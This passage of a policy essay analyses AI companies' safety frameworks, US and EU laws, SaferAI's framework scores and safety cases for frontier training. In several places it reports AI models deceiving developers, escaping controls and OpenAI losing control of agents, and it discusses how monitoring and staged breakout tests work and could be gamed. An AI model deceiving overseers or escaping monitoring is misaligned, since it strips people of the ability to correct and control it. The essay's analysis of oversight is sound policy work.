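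The weak point is the data. One estimate puts the yearly damage from cybercrime worldwide at $500 billion, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, while people reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. Anterola and colleagues prefer the $500 billion figure as a rough guide, and describe their own values for attack volumes, success rates and types of release as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any minimum. They had more success with automated research, where they propose measuring how fast AI normally improves and checking whether a model breaks the trend. They think one such threshold could cover the wording used by all three companies.

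A company can't match its rivals' safety without some way of comparing it, so even an imperfect common measure would help with the problem in Anthropic's appendix. But companies could still ignore the minimum. Anterola and colleagues expect real enforcement only if an oversight body gets the power to audit and penalise companies.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit on development itself. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on a level of capability that none of them would cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would then set the next limit. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards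 at each threshold before going further.

Pachocki suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithm is natural.

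A company can track this without knowing in advance what its next model will be able to do, which is an advantage over most tests of dangerous abilities. But companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,400. If one company's software splits the passage into 2,000 tokens and the other's into 2,800, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. Davidmanheim warned that, for this reason, a simple comparison would make Anthropic look closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that they had not proposed a specific formula and that the adjustment was easy. They are right about the adjustment, since companies could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

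Other objections are harder to answer. Stein-Perlman commented that a developer could make a model worse at predicting text while hardly reducing the abilities it wanted. Davidmanheim thought most other measures would be easier to game, but both agreed that a limit on initial training is insufficient. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Stein-Perlman also raised Karnofsky's old objection to partial pauses, that companies would keep improving their methods while they waited. He thought the limit could end abruptly if someone stole those methods. He would prefer to cap computing power or delay deployment.

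Kaplan still welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. Companies rarely share such data. Sharing it helps each company judge whether the other is ahead, which is part of what Anthropic needs to know before its commitments about competitors can apply. The data doesn't show how well either company protects its models.

The check at each limit is even less settled than the limit itself. Pachocki expects the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble to become less reliable, and his example of a sufficient advance is a successor to them. An AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), notes that OpenAI specified neither the first limit nor the evidence needed to pass it. Downes (2026), in a short commentary on the post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.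 He may well be right if developers wait to agree on the evidence until they have models ready to train, but he goes too far if they agree on it before they reach the limit.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, gives a reason to expect trouble even with an agreed limit. He criticises a related plan that would require companies to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He argues that blocking dangerous deployments may come too late, because stopping may take longer than expected. OpenAI's proposal partly avoids this problem, because it would restrict development before anyone wants to release the model. But Westover also thinks that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on loose judgement under heavy pressure to let work continue, and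 companies could go ahead with official approval.

In the two-developer example, a limit that both companies obeyed would prevent most of the harm from speeding up a rival. Each company would still be tempted to interpret its own results generously, especially if it suspected the other of doing so. A third company that never agreed to the limit could also overtake both, and only binding law could prevent that.

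## Whether frameworks lead to regulation or take its place

Only a law can impose a limit on every developer, and in 2023 people disagreed about whether voluntary frameworks would make such a law more likely. Christiano and METR expected frameworks to give legislators a starting point, while Campos expected officials to accept weak frameworks instead of real rules.

Both predictions could come true. If legislators copy what companies already do, frameworks can make a law more likely to pass and also less demanding. This looks much like what has happened in the United States so far. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares new laws in California, New York and Illinois, all of which deal mainly with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

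### What the laws require

California acted first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. A developer counts as large if it uses more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from its tests, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks from models it uses internally. The law sets no minimum for any of them. A company that chose high thresholds and modest safeguards, described them accurately and followed them would apparently comply.

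SB 53 covers smaller disasters than the early voluntary frameworks did. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody outside the company has to approve the change, so a developer that expects to miss one of its own requirements can remove the requirement first, and the public might not find out for a month.

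Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, failing to publish a required document, failing to report a serious incident, or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines. The law also protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a violation, which makes it harder for a company to break its framework secretly.

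New York's RAISE Act is similar. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the same computing and revenue thresholds and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, but a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. New York also requires large developers to register with a dedicated office. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

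The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. One way to meet them is to sign and follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A signatory must write a framework covering four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must define the levels of risk it considers acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if the risks fall within them. It must also reassess the framework at least once a year and give updates to the regulator, the European AI Office.

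| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary; the duties behind it have applied since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who sees the framework | The public, with redactions allowed | The public | The AI Office; the public may get only a summary |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
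| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | For breaching the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Of the three, Europe's rule on when a developer may proceed comes closest to METR's original pause commitment. The developer still decides what risk is acceptable, so the rule is only as strict as the developer's own criteria. But Europe's fines are much larger than the other two. A fine of 3 percent of turnover would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover.

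### What federal law has changed

California's was the only one of the American state laws in effect by December 2026. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The New York and Illinois laws start in 2027. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

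SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, but Congress has so far left it in place. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). A president can't repeal a state law by order; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Congress had passed no general rules for private AI systems by 4 November, according to the Chinese-language news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026).

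Members of Congress have proposed several:

- A House draft from June would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states from enforcing laws aimed at AI development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
- A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that its sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in.
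- Senate negotiators in September wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes this draft.

The House draft comes closest to what Campos feared, because disclosure would replace any stricter rules the states might write in those three years. The Senate draft would also override the states, but it would give the government a power that no company's framework gives to any outsider.

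### Whether frameworks helped the laws pass

The text of SB 53 is unusually direct evidence against the idea that frameworks persuade governments to do nothing. In its findings, the legislature noted that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It concluded that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. Legislators therefore treated the voluntary documents as a model and the gaps in them as a reason to act, much as Christiano and METR had predicted.

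California might have passed a law even without frameworks. In 2024, when only a few companies had published detailed frameworks, the legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The legislature was therefore willing to require much more than publication before most frameworks existed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how people would use them. He did not base the veto on companies' voluntary promises.

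Frameworks can't have started the process of regulation in Europe, because the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before Anthropic's first policy. But they helped to shape the later code, which calls for a document with risk levels, tests, safeguards and rules for updating. This is recognisably the format that METR and the companies had developed.

SB 53 also became weaker as it moved through the legislature. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Another kept companies' assessments of internally used models out of public view. These changes show that a law can take the form of a framework and still lose much of its intended force, but they don't show that legislators relied on frameworks to protect the public.

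The July 2026 break-in showed one result of this. It fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The law defines four kinds of critical incident. Three require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or damage from a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

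### Separate documents for the regulator

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a compliance document separate from their better-known framework. Anthropic's is the Frontier Compliance Framework. The company describes its RSP as a voluntary policy that may go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework, which applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties.

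One harmless reason for this is that regulators want particular topics covered in a particular form, and the early frameworks were not written for regulators. The law may even have widened the range of risks the companies address. OpenAI's compliance document covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which has its own category in the capability levels of its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's compliance document covers radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks because California's definition of catastrophic risk includes them. Its RSP no longer covers them.

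The separation also lets a company keep its most ambitious promises out of the document that carries penalties. Suppose a developer promises to halt work on any model that reaches its top capability level. California can fine the developer for breaking that promise if it is in the document published for the state, but if it is only in a voluntary policy, the developer can argue that the fine doesn't apply. Its lawyers will probably advise it to put as little as possible in the California document.

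A court might reject the argument. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fits the RSP and the Preparedness Framework well. It also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever a company makes them. The ban would not cover every broken promise, because it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company may sincerely promise to pause and later change its mind.

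SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for a single violation is too small by itself to give a company much reason to keep its promises. A company at the law's revenue minimum takes in about $9.6 million a week, so if pausing as promised lost it a fifth of one week's sales, or $1.9 million, the pause would cost nearly twice the maximum fine. But SB 53 doesn't specify whether each day or each customer counts as a separate violation, so a safeguard that was off for 300 days might bring a fine of up to $1 million or up to $300 million. That uncertainty, the publicity of a lawsuit, and the internal documents a lawsuit could bring out give a company better reasons for caution than the $1 million maximum.

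It is hard to tell whether any developer has promised less because of the law. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which fits the theory but doesn't add much support. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since well before the governor signed the bill, and Anthropic could have left the commitment in its voluntary policy, where the legal risk was probably lower.

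### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both far older than SB 53. Bonta did not base the case on a breach of OpenAI's published framework, and none of the legal claims that Vinyas (2026) lists in *Vinyas's Shortform* is under SB 53.

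Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He alleges that the company misled the public by saying it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it obstructed his investigation. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

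Bonta's choice of the older laws over SB 53 makes sense because they allow more than fines. SB 53 provides for fines and little else against a company that breaks its framework. Under the older laws, Bonta can ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices he objects to. The fines under those laws are less important, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each entity would owe $200,000.

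A developer's public promises can therefore get it into legal trouble even where no AI law applies, because a company that describes safeguards it doesn't have may be misleading its customers. This gives frameworks some unplanned force, and it gives companies another reason to write vaguely. Saying nothing would protect a company only partly, because the nuisance claim concerns OpenAI's conduct and would not need a misleading statement, and because in California a large developer now has to publish a framework anyway.

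Advocacy groups are using the same approach against more companies. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in November. They could not have sued for fines under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek them. No court has decided either case, so it is too early to count them as enforcement.

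### How much law a framework would have to prevent

A framework that makes law less likely can still reduce risk overall if it does enough good inside the company. As a hypothetical example, suppose a strong law would halve the risk of catastrophe and has a 40 percent chance of passing without frameworks. Suppose also that frameworks cut the risk by 10 percent, whether or not the law passes.

1. Without frameworks, the expected risk is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8 of its original level.
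2. With frameworks, and a chance *q* that the law passes, it is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5*q*).
3. The two are equal when 1 − 0.5*q* = 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.889, which makes *q* about 0.22.

So frameworks do net harm only if they lower the chance of the law from 40 percent to below about 22 percent. If the original risk is 10 percent, the 40 percent chance of the law lowers it to 8 percent without frameworks. With frameworks, the risk is 7.2 percent if the chance of the law stays the same, and 9 percent if frameworks make the law impossible.

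The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Changed assumption | Fall in the chance of law at which frameworks start to do net harm |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Frameworks cut risk by only 2 percent | 3 points |
| Frameworks cut risk by 20 percent | 40 points, so they can't do net harm |
| The law would cut risk by 90 percent | 8 points |
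| The law would cut risk by only 20 percent | Frameworks can't do net harm, even if they make the law impossible |
| The law has an 80 percent chance of passing | 13 points |
| Frameworks add nothing once the law has passed | 15 points |

Even a small effect of frameworks on politics is worrying if they barely change what companies do and a strong law would prevent most catastrophes. It is much less worrying if any realistic law would be weak. Campos and Christiano differed on both points, which explains much of their disagreement about politics.

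SB 53 is weak evidence about the chance of passing the law in this example. It may lower risk through transparency, but it requires no safeguards, so expecting it to halve the risk would be very optimistic. Its passage shows that frameworks didn't prevent a modest law. The frameworks might still have made a strong law less likely, or more likely if officials use the new reports to argue for further rules.

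The American record suggests that frameworks could also do harm by weakening a law that passes as expected. If the chance of a law stays at 40 percent but legislators copy the companies' practices instead of writing something stricter, frameworks do net harm once the law cuts risk by less than about 28 percent instead of 50 percent, because 0.9 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.28) is about 0.8. A law could easily lose that much in negotiation, though whether frameworks were the cause would depend on why legislators settled for less.

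### Why law stays close to existing practice

Karnofsky expects law to follow existing practice. On this view, no law yet requires ambitious safeguards or a pause because no company has shown that it can operate under them. SB 53 fits this pattern well, since the legislature took frameworks that the large companies already had and made them compulsory.

But companies also influence what lawmakers will accept, and OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 before it passed. New York's legislature had gone further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version much closer to SB 53. If the industry resists any law that goes beyond its current practice, that resistance is part of the reason law follows practice, and a company can't treat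 the pattern as a political fact that it merely has to adapt to.

This is why critics such as Williams and Freund want the companies to press harder for laws, and Karnofsky's own argument against pausing unilaterally supports them. If a law made every developer meet the same standard, a careful company would no longer lose customers and staff to careless rivals, at least in the countries the law covered. A developer can therefore support a rule it would not adopt alone, and it need not demonstrate the practice first.

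OpenAI has gone some way towards this since the break-in. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major lab to call for changes to the law. But by then OpenAI was already building much stricter monitoring, so the request also fits Karnofsky's pattern. It would impose on rivals a burden that OpenAI had begun to accept, and it would not require anyone to stop. OpenAI also proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, covering conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

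The companies have been less willing to accept rules that could block a product. At a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not commit to automatically withholding a model that failed independent safety tests, according to 張. They may have had reasonable doubts about the tests, but a company that believes voluntary restraint fails because rivals won't join could have said it would accept such a rule if the law applied it to everyone.

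Officials have meanwhile become more ambitious. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). The Senate and Homeland Security proposals would both let the government stop a model, which no company's current practice allows. If Congress passes either, the law will have changed more in response to an accident than in response to three years of frameworks.

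## What a stronger framework would say

California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks but lets them choose the contents, so the law can be only as demanding as those frameworks. The most detailed study of them, SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks as they stood before Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026. The highest score was 34 percent, and a framework that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54 percent.

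### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

SaferAI took 65 criteria from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. They fall into four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. On each criterion, a framework got 0 percent for not mentioning the subject, 50 percent for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will".

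| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
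| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

For the last row, SaferAI took the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. The row combines, for example, Amazon's nearly three-page description of its security, which names the encryption standards, with G42's committee of senior managers for AI risk and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from outside the five leading developers.

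The 54 percent figure probably makes improvement look a little easier than it is. A company with weaker models can promise a lot because it may never have to act on the promise. Picking the highest of twelve scores also tends to select scores that were too generous. Still, the median framework could become twice as good as it is now while remaining well below 54 percent.

The gap between the median and the best practice is widest in governance, at 55 percentage points, and narrowest in risk analysis, at 22. SaferAI suggests these are different problems. AI companies can copy the risk officers, board committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have had for decades. There is less to copy in risk analysis, because nobody has an established method for calculating the risk from a new AI model.

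### What nearly every framework lacked

No company stated what probability of a given harm it would consider unacceptable, which was Campos's main complaint in 2023. OpenAI defines how large a harm must be to count as severe, but not what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set a threshold for misuse of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but set none for loss of control. Hardly any company described how it would choose an acceptable level of risk, or whether it would consult anyone outside the company.

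The companies also made almost no commitment to look for dangers they had not already listed. Nine scored zero on this, and none scored above 10 percent. In its first framework, OpenAI had promised a dedicated effort to find new kinds of risk and admitted that its list was almost certainly incomplete. The omission matters in practice, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 mainly because of deception, which has no capability level in its framework.

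To address the risk that people lose control of a model, most frameworks described research instead of protections. The median score for measures against this risk was 6 percent. Anthropic promised to develop an affirmative case that its models were safe but gave no plan for doing so, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was researching approaches.

Many promises, especially those to stop work, also included qualifiers such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". No company scored above 50 percent for its commitment to halt development. xAI, one of the four that scored 50 percent, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

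Ten of the twelve companies explained reasonably well how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But the decision usually belongs to top executives, who also have to worry about revenue, and the frameworks seldom name anyone else who can stop a release. OpenAI and Naver were exceptions, because their boards can overrule management. Only Anthropic had a clearly defined risk officer, and SaferAI could not tell whether that officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them. Seven companies did not mention internal auditors.

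Two companies weakened their frameworks during the study, and SaferAI found no clear justification for either revision. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. In one threshold, Google DeepMind replaced a figure of about twice the 2020–2024 pace of AI research with "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

SaferAI concluded that the frameworks might help companies improve their own risk management more than they help outsiders hold those companies to account.

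### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI scored what companies wrote, which can differ from what they do. xAI's framework promised to share test results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. A company can also be more careful than its framework suggests. SaferAI also checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was any good, so a company could score well for a clear capability threshold that was far too high.

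The criteria describe what mature industries do after decades of practice, and SaferAI calls them aspirational. Anthropic's score of 34 percent therefore doesn't mean it did a third of what was possible in 2025. SaferAI also has a stake in the subject. Campos, who co-wrote the study, had argued since 2023 that AI companies should adopt this kind of risk management, and SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third.

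The study's score for Anthropic, which ranked first, is also out of date. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still had the pause commitment. The current version would probably lose points for dropping that commitment and might gain some for its Risk Reports. The scoring also predates OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

SaferAI does not seem to have scored the frameworks again, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July 2026. Their grades for safety frameworks ranged from B− to F, and five got a D or lower. The two studies are too different to show whether the frameworks have improved. The index has only four indicators for frameworks, and it also draws on information from the companies, according to MITSMR Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. It also includes Chinese developers that SaferAI left out.

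SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute do agree about what the frameworks are missing. The institute found that even the fuller frameworks of 2026 sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. This agreement makes it less likely that SaferAI's main findings come from its choice of criteria.

### Rewriting a vague clause

SaferAI would fix vague text by pairing two measurements. A risk indicator measures how dangerous a model is, for instance by its score on a hacking test. A control indicator measures how well a safeguard works, for instance by the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. The framework sets a threshold for each. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguard must meet the control threshold, or work stops. The company must also explain why a safeguard that meets its threshold will keep the risk at an acceptable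 level.

No framework had much detail on safeguard thresholds for misuse. SaferAI's example of such a threshold is a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent, and no company scored above 10 percent for setting a comparable threshold.

OpenAI's framework has a clause that shows the problem. If a model reaches the Critical level while still in development, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks", whether or not it plans to release the model. This clause has mattered since September, when the company rated Astra Critical for hacking. But a reader can't tell from it how small the risk has to be, how anyone would check, or how quickly the company has to act. Here is how it might read for hacking, with invented numbers:

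> We accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model in development causes severe harm by hacking. Every two weeks during training, we give the model our best tools and have it attack 20 well-defended test networks. If it breaks into two or more without human help, or if we miss a test, we stop training and using the model within 24 hours, except to test safeguards. Before work resumes, a team that did not build the safeguards stages 1,200 attempts to break out of our systems, and our monitoring must catch every one in time for staff to stop it. The head of safety decides whether the safeguards have passed. Only the board's safety committee can overrule a refusal, and it must publish its reasons within seven days.

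The figure of 1,200 follows from the risk in the first line and two guesses. The guesses are that a Critical model would make 20 serious attempts to break out each year, and that 1 in 500 of the attempts that monitoring missed would end in severe harm.

1. If monitoring missed every attempt, the company would expect 20 ÷ 500 = 0.04 cases of severe harm a year.
2. To bring this down to 0.0001, monitoring can miss at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.04 = 0.0025 of the attempts, or 1 in 400.
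3. If it really missed 1 in 400, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of catching 1,200 in a row. A perfect result is therefore fairly good evidence that it misses fewer.

A perfect result on only 300 staged attempts would show, with the same confidence, that monitoring missed fewer than 1 in 100. The yearly risk could then be as high as 1 in 2,500, four times the limit. A company that states an acceptable risk can therefore work out how demanding its tests have to be. Without that figure, it can choose whatever test it expects to pass.

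The guesses are weak because nobody has good data on how often a missed attempt would lead to severe harm. If 1 in 50 did, the risk would be ten times higher. A capable model might also find ways out that the people staging the attempts never thought of. But anyone could see and dispute these guesses, which they can't do when a company writes only that it has "sufficiently" reduced the risk.

The new clause would also have removed OpenAI's freedom to choose when to rate Astra Critical. A test score would have triggered the stop, so the company couldn't have postponed it by delaying a formal finding.

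OpenAI already uses some rules of this kind outside its framework. Its monitoring system aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An attack could therefore run for an hour after the system detects it, which is a long time for a fast model. Outsiders can work this out only because OpenAI published the numbers. The company's rewrite of its framework would be a good time to add them.

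### Whether detailed rules get the wrong result

Karnofsky thinks rigid commitments can easily backfire. If staff consider a required measure unreasonable, they may work hard to meet its letter and ignore its purpose. This work often falls to the people who care most about safety, so a bad rule can take them away from more important problems. And if rules burden the business heavily for a small gain in safety, people inside and outside the company may turn against safety work in general. He wants the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", and he would rather see companies compete on what they publish and do than on how strict their promises sound.

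SaferAI's own scores partly support him. Anthropic, like every other company, scored 10 percent or less for putting numbers on how well its safeguards against misuse had to work. Its ASL-3 standard required only that attackers be "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. Yet this standard led to the jailbreak filters, the clearest case of a framework changing what a developer did. So a clause without numbers can work well if the company's leaders take it seriously.

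The rewritten clause could fail in the way Karnofsky describes. The team could stage 1,200 easy attempts, or engineers could tune the monitoring to recognise the staged ones. But vague text doesn't prevent this either, because a company that has to make its safeguards "sufficient" can meet the letter of that requirement with even less effort.

His objection applies much more to the clause's numerical proxies for safety than to its deadlines and named decision-makers. A proxy such as the share of attempts that monitoring catches can become a target in itself, and the company may need to replace it as models change. Deadlines and named decision-makers are harder to game and don't depend on predicting what future models will be like, so companies have the least excuse for being vague about who decides and by when.

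### Requiring an argument in place of a list

A framework can also require the company to argue that a particular model is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. If a framework only lists measures, such as filters and security controls, the company complies by putting them in place. With a safety case, the company also has to show that those measures are enough for this model, and a reviewer can reject the argument even if every measure is working.

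The simplest safety cases argue that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) gives a template for making this argument about hacking. Such an argument might rest on three claims, all of which must be true: that an attacker would need the model to find unknown flaws in well-defended systems, that the model failed to do this in tests, and that the tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it.

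OpenAI has found that Astra has dangerous hacking ability, so it can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that ability. It has to show either that its controls would prevent harm even if Astra tried to cause it, or that Astra is very unlikely to try. Both are much harder to test than whether the model has the ability.

On 28 September 2026, the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it published early guidelines for safety cases that cover training as well as release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since AI models may be too complex for arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

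The guidelines are more specific than OpenAI's framework about who does what. A Chinese-language summary by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the process:

1. The training team explains how it has trained the model to behave well, isolated it from other systems and monitored it. This includes checking whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
2. Another staff member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
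3. Senior leaders review the case, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company has a plan ready to pause all the affected runs at once.

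The leader responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case and any incidents, and this would count in performance reviews. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings.

This would fill several of the gaps that SaferAI found. People in named positions can stop work, and whoever writes the dissent report has to look for dangers that the training team missed. But the guidelines, as described, set no acceptable level of risk, so two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to continue. OpenAI says it is working on a framework to codify these practices, but until it does, they are a description of good practice that it can change at any time.

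The dissent report will also work only if staff feel free to dissent. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, and they acknowledged that other accounts were circulating. If they are right that staff are afraid to speak, a dissent report could become a formality.

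Westover's main worry, that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a dangerously capable model, also applies to OpenAI's guidelines. He also points out that complicated arguments are hard to standardise, so reviewers might treat one company more leniently than another. And if a bad test result can block a model, a company has a reason to avoid the tests most likely to go badly. As a stopgap, Westover prefers simple legal limits, such as a ban on using any AI model less than six months old for AI research. Such a ban would stop some harmless work, but companies would have very little room to argue their way around it.

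Measurable clauses and safety cases make up for some of each other's faults. A measurable clause sets a minimum that the company can't argue its way out of, and a safety case makes the company consider dangers that nobody thought of when writing the clause. In the hacking example, the company could require both a perfect score on the staged attempts and a written argument that those attempts were realistic.

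### What companies could write now

Some of the gaps are there only because companies haven't chosen to close them. Others need methods that don't exist yet.

| Gap | What a company could write now | What needs better science |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | The highest yearly chance of a stated harm that it will accept | Estimating a model's risk well enough to show that it is below this level |
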